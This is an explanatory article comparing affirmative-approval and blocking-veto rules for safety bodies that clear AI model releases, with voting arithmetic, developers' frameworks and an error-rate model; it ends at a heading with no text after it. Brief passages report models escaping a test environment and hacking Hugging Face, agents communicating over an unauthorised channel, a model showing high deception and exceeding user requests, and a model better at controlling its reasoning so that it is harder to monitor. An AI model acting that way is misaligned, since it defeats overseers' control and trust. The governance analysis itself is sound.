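# Approval or veto: how a safety body's consent to AI releases can be designed

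## What is the difference between approving a release and being able to veto it?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers give a safety committee a part in deciding whether people outside the project may use a newly trained model, and policy researchers have proposed giving a government agency a similar role. Under affirmative approval, the developer can't release the model until the safety body says yes. Under a blocking veto, the developer can release it unless the safety body objects. If the body doesn't respond, the release is therefore blocked under affirmative approval but goes ahead under a blocking veto.

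### Releases and the bodies that review them

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) distinguishes two acts that people call a "release". A developer can upload a model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, to a site where anyone can download them, as Meta does with its Llama models. Or it can keep the parameters and let users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Other arrangements fall in between, such as access for researchers only, and staged releases in which the developer widens access gradually and watches how people use the model at each step. "Release" here means any of these.

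Inside a company, the executives and product teams who want to launch a model ask to release it, while the company itself applies if a government agency decides. The safety body is the committee, officer or agency whose consent or objection affects the decision. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, list overseeing model releases among six jobs that a company could give such a board. The board may sit inside the company or be a separate legal entity under contract to it. A large developer may have several layers of oversight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the company's board of directors oversees those decisions. The usual precedents for a government regulator are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides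 whether companies may sell a drug, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether to approve aircraft designs. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar regulator for the most capable AI models.

A safety body that can only advise has neither approval power nor a veto, though its members can still resign or go public. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an in-house board's decisions legally binding, whereas a company can sign a contract that binds it to an outside board's decisions. Even a binding decision need not be final. The contract might let the company's directors override the safety body, meaning that they can proceed or stop despite its decision or before it has decided. Or it might allow an appeal, which is a request for a higher body, usually the full board of directors, to decide the case again.

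### What silence means

The British Parliament uses both rules for the detailed regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act. According to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*, about a quarter of these go through the "affirmative procedure", in which both Houses normally have to approve a regulation before it becomes law. Most of the rest follow the "negative procedure", in which the minister signs the regulation and it stands unless either House votes it down within a set period, usually 40 days, not counting long adjournments. A review clock is a time limit of this kind, together with the rules on what starts, stops and extends it.

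A developer could adopt notify-and-wait, a time-limited blocking veto that is close to the negative procedure. It would notify its safety committee of a launch and go ahead after, say, two weeks unless the committee stopped it.

Refusals are rare under both procedures. The House of Commons last annulled a negative instrument in 1979, according to the UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, and last failed to pass an affirmative one in 1978. A government with a Commons majority seldom loses a vote of any kind, so these figures are weak evidence of how a committee of independent members would vote. A more informative difference is who has to get the matter onto the agenda. Ministers have to do this for their regulation under the affirmative procedure, whereas under the negative procedure objectors have to do it for their motion, and the government has no obligation to find time for the debate.

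The same person's silence can count as approval in one case and as a veto in another. A US president has ten days to review a bill from Congress. If the president does nothing and Congress stays in session, the bill becomes law without a signature. This is a deemed approval, which means the rules treat approval as given because a deadline passed without a decision. But if Congress adjourns during those ten days, the unsigned bill dies, as the US Senate's glossary explains under *pocket veto*. The president does nothing in both cases, but the rules set a different default outcome, which is the result that follows when the decision-maker makes no valid decision.

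The default is also not always clear from the text. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour out of 15, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, an abstention by one of the five permanent members does not block a resolution, although the wording seems to require all five to vote yes and some early legal commentators read it that way. Sievers and Daws (2020) trace how this practice developed in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*. The Soviet Union abstained on a resolution in April 1946 and the Council adopted it anyway. Dozens of similar cases followed, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that a permanent member who abstains does not object. In December 1973 the Council adopted a resolution with ten votes in favour, none of them from a permanent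 member, as four abstained and China took no part. The Council therefore combines approval and veto, since an abstention does not count towards the nine votes needed but does not veto the resolution either.

It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval or a veto. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gives the committee authority to delay a release until its safety concerns are met, which reads like a veto. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee has an "approval right" that includes halting releases. OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle the question, so outsiders cannot tell what would happen to a model if the committee failed to respond.

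### A committee of five

Suppose a developer asks its five-member safety committee about releasing a new model. Two members vote for release, one votes against, and two have not responded by the deadline.

| Rule | The count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Approval by three votes | Two in favour, one too few | The model stays unreleased |
| (b) Veto needing three objections | One objection, two too few | The developer may release |
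| (c) Veto that any one member can cast | One objection, which is enough | The model stays unreleased |

Rules (a) and (c) both block the release here, but for different reasons. Under (a), the model is one yes vote short, so a yes from either absent member would allow the release. Under (c), the objection blocks it, and only the objector can change the result. If the objector had also stayed silent, (a) would still block the release but (c) would allow it.

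When all five members vote, approval by three and a veto by three always give the same result, because anyone who is not in favour is against. If the two absent members both vote yes, the count is four to one, and (a) and (b) both allow the release. If both vote no, it is two to three, and both forbid it. If they split, it is three to two, and both allow it.

Suppose a body has *n* members, approval requires *a* votes in favour, and a veto requires *v* objections. If every member votes yes or no, a release avoids a veto exactly when at least *n* − *v* + 1 members vote for it. The two rules therefore always give the same result when *a* = *n* − *v* + 1. With five members, requiring three votes for approval is equivalent to requiring three objections for a veto, and letting any one member veto is equivalent to requiring unanimous approval.

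An approval rule and its matching veto can give different results when some members stay silent. Suppose *y* members vote yes, *s* members say nothing, and approval requires *a* yes votes. Under the approval rule, the release goes ahead if *y* is at least *a*. Under the matching veto, it goes ahead if *y* + *s* is at least *a*, so the veto in effect counts silent members as yes votes. In the example, *y* is two, *s* is two and *a* is three, so the release fails under the approval rule with two and goes ahead under the veto with four.

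This assumes that the committee counts votes against its full membership. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board can instead require a majority of the members present, as Meta's Oversight Board does for its rulings on Facebook and Instagram content. If only the three who voted count as present, two to one is a majority and the committee has approved the model. A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, could reverse that result again. With a quorum of four, the committee has made no valid decision, so the default outcome applies.

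### Four choices that people run together

One choice in designing a safety body is whether a release can go ahead if the body doesn't respond. People arguing about "veto power" tend to confuse this choice with three others.

The burden of proof is the question most easily confused with the choice between approval and veto. The burden lies on the developer if it must show that the model is safe, and on the safety body if it must show that the model is dangerous. Either party can bear the burden under either approval or a veto, so a developer that must prove safety does not necessarily have to wait for a yes. In 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, the US Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. But as *Certified Safe* recounts, it gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and the company could start selling if the agency did not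 act in time.

| | Developer must show safety | Safety body must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means no | US drug approval today | A committee must sign every release, and may refuse only on evidence of harm |
| Silence means yes | The US drug law of 1938 | A committee has two weeks to object, and may object only on evidence of harm |

The burden of proof determines how members should vote when they are unsure, whereas the default outcome determines how missing votes are treated. Suppose the two absent members in the example reply that they have read everything and find the evidence inconclusive. If the developer carries the burden, both should vote no, and the model is rejected by three votes to two. If the committee carries it, both should vote yes, and the model is approved by four votes to one. Each result is the same under rules (a) and (b) because everyone has now voted.

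The number of votes required is a separate choice. A veto can require a majority, although the word suggests one person blocking a decision, as in the Security Council. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) offers a model charter for a university committee on which any member can start a veto, but five of the eight must support it. By the arithmetic above, if everyone votes, this is equivalent to requiring only four votes for approval. Approval can likewise require one signature or several. Two-key consent requires two named parties, such as the chief executive and the safety committee, to agree. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic requires this of its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust in some special cases. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high voting threshold or quorum can bias a board towards inaction, which holds models back if the board must approve them but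 lets them out if the board can only veto them.

The safety body's approval can come before or after a release. In an emergency, British ministers can bring some regulations into force at once, as they did with the coronavirus lockdowns, but the regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. A developer could likewise release a model that runs on its own computers before getting approval, since it can switch off access if the safety body refuses. This wouldn't work for a model whose parameters people can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel as especially important because nobody can revoke such a release. If the safety body refuses a month later, it may still stop the next model, but people will already have copies of this one.

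### Where the two rules part

Approval and veto rules with matched thresholds give the same result when everybody votes, so the choice between them matters only when someone does not vote or the thresholds do not match. The possible mistakes are a wrongful release, which is releasing a model that the developer should have held back, and a wrongful hold, which is holding back a model that was safe to release. How often each occurs depends on how likely the reviewers are to err.

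Silence from members is a common risk because few people sit on safety bodies full time. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's committee has only part-time board members. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, had two official meetings a year. An abstention has the same effect as silence unless the committee's rules provide otherwise. Members abstain for reasons that should worry a developer, such as feeling too poorly informed to vote.

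Approval and veto can lead to different outcomes even when every member votes. If a committee of six splits three to three, there is no majority to approve the release and none to veto it. The model is therefore withheld if release requires approval, but released if the committee only has a veto. The outcomes differ because requiring four votes to approve and four to veto does not satisfy the matching condition for six members.

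A committee that misses its deadline has given no answer as a body, even if its members have met, argued and asked for another week. A developer under notify-and-wait may then launch, while one that needs approval must keep waiting, possibly for a long time.

Missing information causes problems earlier in the process. Schuett and colleagues observe that a company can withhold facts from its board, supply them late or bury them in long documents, even without intending to. If a release needs the committee's approval, the developer has a reason to answer its questions quickly. If the release goes ahead unless the committee objects by a deadline, slow answers help the developer, though the committee can still object on the ground that it does not know enough. The chair of OpenAI's committee, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests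 for information before final review had delayed a model on many other occasions. In those cases, at least, the company apparently waited for the committee to finish.

The last situation is a release that nobody submits for review. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports a more direct example from sworn testimony. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said that chief executive Sam Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviews models before release. Neither an approval rule nor a veto physically prevents a company from skipping review. Under affirmative approval,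 though, an engineer or a lawyer can ask to see the committee's approval, and launching without it is a breach. Under a plain veto they have nothing to ask for, because the lack of an objection doesn't show whether the committee examined the model or never heard of it. Notify-and-wait partly fixes this, provided that the waiting period starts only when the committee receives the notice.

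## Which rule do the leading AI developers use?

At most leading developers, someone must approve a model before it is released, usually an executive. Committees and boards further from the product tend to have either a veto or no formal power, in which case they advise or learn of the decision afterwards. Google's internal councils come closer to being a safety body whose approval is required. Anthropic requires its board's approval in one special case, and OpenAI's board committee may have a stronger power than the company has made public.

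### OpenAI's route from test results to release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and a model at the Critical level opens a new route. "Severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

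The procedure applies to every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and to some updates and internal systems. Staff first run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders who recommend safeguards. The group judges whether the model has reached a capability level. If it can't tell, it can ask for more thorough testing, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by outside experts.

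For a model that has reached the High level, staff also write a Safeguards Report that explains how the harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they performed in tests, and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone they choose, receives the recommendation and makes the final decision, and may accept the remaining risk.

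OpenAI states that the chief executive can decide without the advisory group if it doesn't respond, and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Company leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. The group therefore has neither approval power nor a veto. However, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, so colleagues would probably find out if the chief executive ignored the group's advice.

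The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Taken alone, the framework gives the committee and the board a veto, with no deadline for any of these reviews and no procedure for an appeal. It does include a fast track for risks that develop suddenly.

### What the committee is entitled to do

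The framework predates OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit that had controlled it kept narrower powers. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for commitments.

One commitment concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which stays with the nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". For example, if a model falls below the High level on all three dangers, the framework requires no special safeguards and the chief executive could launch it. The committee may still stop the release for a reason the framework doesn't list.

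The power of OpenAI's safety committee to stop a release is a veto. Not For Private Gain describes an approval right that covers the company's "actions relating to safety and security", according to the agreements it quotes. If every model release counts as such an action, OpenAI needs the committee's approval for each one. If the phrase covers only changes to safety procedures, for example, a release might need no approval. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

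The agreements don't settle which rule OpenAI uses. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), they require the committee's powers to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", which is apparently described in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has never published. The campaign has since asked OpenAI to release the contract's wording and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

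Press accounts are no clearer. In September 2026, Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* said the committee had "final authority" over releases. That phrase fits either rule, because a body can have final authority whether releases must wait for its approval or can go ahead unless it vetoes them.

### What the committee has done

The best evidence of how the committee works in practice is still the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had caused other delays, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

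Kolter's wording is consistent with either an approval right or a veto. A committee with an approval right wouldn't normally need to request a delay, because it could simply withhold approval. But Kolter also spoke of questions before a "final review", which suggests that each release has to pass the committee, as it would under an approval right. A company might also choose to wait for a committee that holds only a veto. Kolter's testimony establishes that the committee has slowed releases, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or why. Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee let through a model that it should have stopped.

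Its independence from the company is limited. In early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The campaign Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them, Adam D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Jay Peters of The Verge listed him among the committee's four members in 2024. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the campaign worries that this could lead the committee to favour faster releases.

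Some of the 2025 commitments have the opposite effect. When deciding on safety and security, company directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice also obtained a right for the committee's chair, who cannot sit on the company's board, to attend all the board's meetings and receive the information directors get. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could, in principle, intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

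Staffing may matter more than formal independence. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. A committee that lacks the staff to examine a model can decline to approve it under an approval rule, but under a veto it has to find a problem before the release, mostly from information the company supplies.

The committee's role was also unclear in the most serious safety failure OpenAI has disclosed. In July 2026 the company revealed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. A rule requiring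 approval before release would not have covered this case, because the harm came from testing inside the company.

### One Astra released, one withheld

OpenAI faced two difficult release decisions in September 2026, the first of which concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on 3 September.

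The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model is at the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and added protections, including encrypted model files, tighter isolation and closer monitoring. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising these measures and should have written the standard first.

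OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, describes the model's new protections and some remaining weaknesses. For example, Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. The overview does not name who approved the release. The committee could have stopped it, but there is no confirmation that the committee voted to clear the model or even reviewed it.

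OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" tests of the model's behaviour, run before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI followed these with a period of restricted use, and its monitoring system alerts people who can stop a task. Blocking tests work like affirmative approval, with a test result in place of a vote. This avoids the problem of members abstaining or missing meetings, but somebody still has to choose the pass mark and decide which behaviour to test.

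On 9 September, six days after the release, Paul Christiano joined the committee. He had led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making models follow human intentions, and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published that day, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that AI would soon slip irreversibly out of human control. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The committee doesn't yet meet that standard because its decisions are unpublished.

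Reports differ on which OpenAI boards Christiano joined. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he joined both the company's and the nonprofit's, but his own statement and the announcement by the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, mention only the nonprofit's. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director, besides Kolter, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano would meet that promise only if he stayed off the company's board.

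In the second decision, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

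Deception can affect a decision under the framework, although it is not one of the framework's three dangers. A developer with a model at the High level has to show why the model won't cause severe harm by itself, and one argument OpenAI accepts is that the model shows very little deception or scheming. That argument is weaker if the model deceives more than its predecessor. The Safety Advisory Group could therefore have advised against the release under the framework, and the committee could have halted it for any safety reason.

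None of the accounts identifies who made the decision. Jain gave the reasons, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributed the choice to the company as a whole. The chief executive may have followed the advisory group's recommendation, or the committee may have insisted. The case is therefore poor evidence about the committee's power. If a company's managers decide against a release, the model stays unreleased under either affirmative approval or a veto, so neither rule is tested.

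The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 does show that OpenAI would accept a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for what he calls a "seemingly unilateral" decision, but argues that no private company should make it, because a rival under the same pressure might choose differently. The refusal applied only to this version, and OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

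### A framework out of step with the company

Not For Private Gain reported that, as of early September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although it had promised to review the document at least once a year. The framework still refers to a single board of directors, but there are now two, and it doesn't specify which of them may reverse a decision. It also omits the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the framework needed revision, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing one.

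In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach, but the newer one carries most of the legal force. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow the framework it publishes under the state's law. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer document leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a level and whether its safeguards are good enough. If OpenAI skipped those steps, it would break its own policy but perhaps not the law.

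### Anthropic's two officers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide on a release. They then notify the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

This differs from notify-and-wait because the two officers don't have to give the board or the trust time to object. If the board and the trust say nothing, the release goes ahead. The board could still intervene through its ordinary authority over the chief executive, but it would have to act on its own initiative, and quickly if the launch was close.

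The policy makes an exception when Anthropic relies heavily on an argument from marginal risk, which holds that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose much the same risk. The board and the trust must then both approve the risk report, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and the protections against them. Either body can block the report by not approving it. This is one of the special cases of two-key consent that GovAI identified in version 3.0 of the policy.

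The exception applies where management's judgment is most open to doubt. An argument from marginal risk can justify releasing a model that the company would otherwise consider too dangerous, and competition gives executives a reason to find it persuasive. The protection is weaker if the two officers decide whether the argument plays a major enough role to require approval, because they then control whether the stricter rule applies. It is also limited because the board and the trust approve a report rather than a particular model, so they can hold back a release only if it has to wait for the report.

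Both OpenAI and Anthropic let the chief executive decide on ordinary releases. OpenAI's committee has a stated power to halt any release, which Anthropic's trust lacks in ordinary cases. But Anthropic has said publicly when its board and trust must give approval, while OpenAI has not done so for its committee.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have published less about who decides. The rules described here come from documents of 2025, and companies revise these often.

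Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, comes closest to requiring affirmative approval by a safety body. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. When a model reaches one, its developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. General release requires an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate, so if that body makes no decision, the model isn't released. The February 2025 version names several internal councils that could fill this role, including the AGI Safety Council, but the framework doesn't specify how they vote or what happens if they split. A model below every critical level needs no approval under this rule.

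Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), staff assess a model before and after adding safeguards, then recommend whether to deploy it. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) is similar. Reviewers assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team asks for more information, requires further safeguards or approves the release. Meta commits not to release the model if the risk remains high. At both companies, the release waits if executives don't respond, but no separate safety body has to agree to it.

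xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, relied more on numbers. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set limits that a model should meet before deployment. For instance, it should answer fewer than one in 20 requests on restricted subjects, such as how to make chemical weapons. The company planned to name "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, but it didn't identify a person or committee that has to approve a launch. A numerical limit can work as an approval rule if a failed test really does stop the release. The framework leaves open who would enforce that.

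| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | If the safety body is silent | Who else can stop the release | Deadline and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Advisory group: no effect. Board committee: unclear | Safety and Security Committee; the board | No deadline; no appeal procedure, though the board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic, ordinary case | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The release goes ahead | The board, through its general authority | None known |
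| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | Staff who assess the model | The same two officers; board and trust must approve the risk report | The report lacks approval | Either the board or the trust | None known |
| Google | Staff who write the safety case | Internal governance body | The model waits, if it has reached a critical level | None named | None known |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | No separate body | None named | None known |
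| Meta | Review teams | Leadership team | No separate body | None named | None known |
| xAI | None named | None named | No separate body | None named | None known |

The lack of deadlines affects the two rules differently. An executive who must approve a release can take as long as the evidence requires, and colleagues who want to launch have good reason to press for an answer. A committee with only a veto has no guaranteed time to use it. If the chief executive approves a model on Monday and the company launches it on Tuesday, the committee has one day to veto the release.

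### The Deployment Safety Board

A company can fail to follow an approval rule. Microsoft and OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor, had earlier agreed to set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine with users in India, reportedly without the board's approval.

The episode became public in June 2024, when Kevin Roose reported it in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance*. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who said colleagues had told him about it. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had run small tests of an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely,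 and that the board then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

The rule failed partly because Microsoft already had the model. It could give users access to GPT-4 without any action by the joint board, so the approval was only an obligation. An approval rule is harder to bypass if the engineers who turn on access must see the approval first, or if someone outside the product team controls access.

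The size of the test may also have mattered, because a team that thinks of a release as a public launch could see a trial with a small share of users in one country as a step before release. But those users were members of the public using an unreviewed model. An approval rule therefore has to define which trials count as a release, and a veto needs the same definition to settle when the developer must give notice.

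The requirement still had some value after the fact, since employees could report the missing approval and Microsoft could confirm it. Keach Hagey describes a related incident in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025). Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for evidence and found that the joint board had approved only one.

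## How does each rule change the chance of a wrong decision?

Developers have disclosed too few release decisions to show how often a safety body gets one wrong, but a simple mathematical model can show how the choice of rule affects the chance of releasing a dangerous model or holding back a safe one. If many members stay silent, affirmative approval holds back a large share of safe models, and a blocking veto lets out a large share of dangerous ones.

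### Two reviewers

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's mistakes depend on the way it combines the judgments of fallible people. The working paper behind it (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two extreme arrangements. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher one accept it. In a "polyarchy", such as a market with two competing firms, one acceptance is enough, so a project that one firm rejects can still go ahead at the other. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

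Suppose each of two reviewers accepts 90% of safe AI models and 20% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. If both must accept a model, 81% of safe models (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of dangerous ones (0.2 × 0.2) are released. If one acceptance is enough, a model is blocked only when both reviewers reject it, so 99% of safe models and 36% of dangerous ones are released.

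The two arrangements treat a model differently only when the reviewers disagree about it. Sah and Stiglitz used this to find which is better. If 2% of 10,000 candidate models are dangerous, the reviewers would disagree about 1,764 safe models and 64 dangerous ones. That is about 28 safe models for each dangerous one, so holding them all back is worthwhile if a wrongful release does more than about 28 times as much harm as a wrongful hold.

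Sah and Stiglitz also considered projects that go ahead unless someone vetoes them. If both reviewers must veto to stop a project, the result is the same as when one acceptance is enough. If either can veto alone, the result is the same as when both must accept. The only practical difference they saw was that a reviewer who vetoes a project has to tell the others. But their model assumes that reviewers always give an answer.

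### A committee that needs *k* votes

Most safety bodies have more than two members and need neither unanimity nor a single vote. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed a committee of *n* members that accepts a project when at least *k* of them vote for it. If each member independently votes yes with probability *p*, the chance of acceptance is

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

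Each term is the chance of exactly *j* yes votes, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. If *k* equals *n*, the sum reduces to pⁿ, the formula for the hierarchy. If *k* is one, it reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula for the polyarchy.

Suppose each member of a five-person committee, voting independently, would release 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If a release needs three votes, the chance that the committee releases a dangerous model is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or 5.8%. Replacing 0.2 with 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.1 gives 99.1% for a safe model. The committee is therefore far more accurate than any one member.

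The matching veto, which needs three objections, gives the same figures when all five vote.

### When members don't respond

Now suppose that each member reviews the model with probability 0.6 and otherwise says nothing. A member then votes for a dangerous model with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and for a safe one with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The chance that a member objects is 0.48 for a dangerous model and 0.06 for a safe one. With these values, the formula gives very different results for the two rules.

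| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| Either rule, all five members vote | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| Approval by three, each member responds with probability 0.6 | 1.4% | 57% |
| Veto needing three objections, each member responds with probability 0.6 | 54% | 99.8% |

On average, only three of the five members respond. Releasing the model under approval by three therefore takes a yes from nearly everyone who responds, while stopping it under a veto by three takes an objection from nearly everyone who responds.

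A bigger committee doesn't necessarily make better decisions. Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that a very large committee makes almost perfect decisions if the required share of votes lies between the share of members who would accept a bad project and the share who would accept a good one. If 60% of members respond in such a committee, about 54% of the whole membership votes for a safe model and 12% for a dangerous one. Approval by a simple majority therefore works well, but a three-fifths requirement would block nearly every safe model. A veto that needs a majority would almost never succeed, because only about 48% of the membership objects to a dangerous model.

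### The break-even cost

The better rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful hold. Suppose again that 2% of candidates are dangerous, this time out of 10,000. Approval by three would prevent about 105 wrongful releases that the veto would allow, but would cause about 4,150 more wrongful holds. Approval is therefore better if a wrongful release is more than about 40 times as bad as a wrongful hold.

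In general, if a share *d* of candidates is dangerous, approval wins when the cost ratio exceeds

((1 − d) ÷ d) × (extra share of safe models the veto releases ÷ extra share of dangerous models the veto releases)

In the example this is 49 × (0.423 ÷ 0.523), or about 40.

| Chance that each member responds | Break-even if 1% are dangerous | If 2% are dangerous | If 10% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
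| 0.9 | 47 | 23 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 40 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 92 | 46 | 8 |

The break-even ratio falls quickly as dangerous models become more common. It rises as participation falls, because approval then holds back more safe models for each dangerous one it stops. If nobody responded, approval would release nothing and the veto would release everything, so the break-even ratio would equal the ratio of safe models to dangerous ones, which is 49 if 2% of models are dangerous. The ratio falls towards 16 as participation approaches 100%, but the choice of rule then hardly matters because the two rules almost always agree.

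Whether the ratio exceeds 40 depends on both the scale of the harm, which is large for what OpenAI counts as severe, and how likely a dangerous model is to cause it. If every wrongful release cost $100 billion, approval would be the better rule as long as a wrongful hold cost less than $2.5 billion. If only one in 100 wrongful releases caused a disaster of that size, their average cost would be $1 billion, and the limit for a wrongful hold would fall to $25 million. A long delay to a leading model could cost a large developer more than that.

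The calculation also assumes that members are equally likely to respond under both rules, which is doubtful. A developer has a reason to chase absent members under approval, where it needs three votes, but not under the veto, where their silence helps it. Suppose each member responds with probability 0.9 under approval but 0.6 under the veto. Approval then lets through 4.4% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, and the break-even falls from 40 to about 5. This benefit would shrink if chased members voted yes without reading the evidence.

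### A lower threshold for the veto

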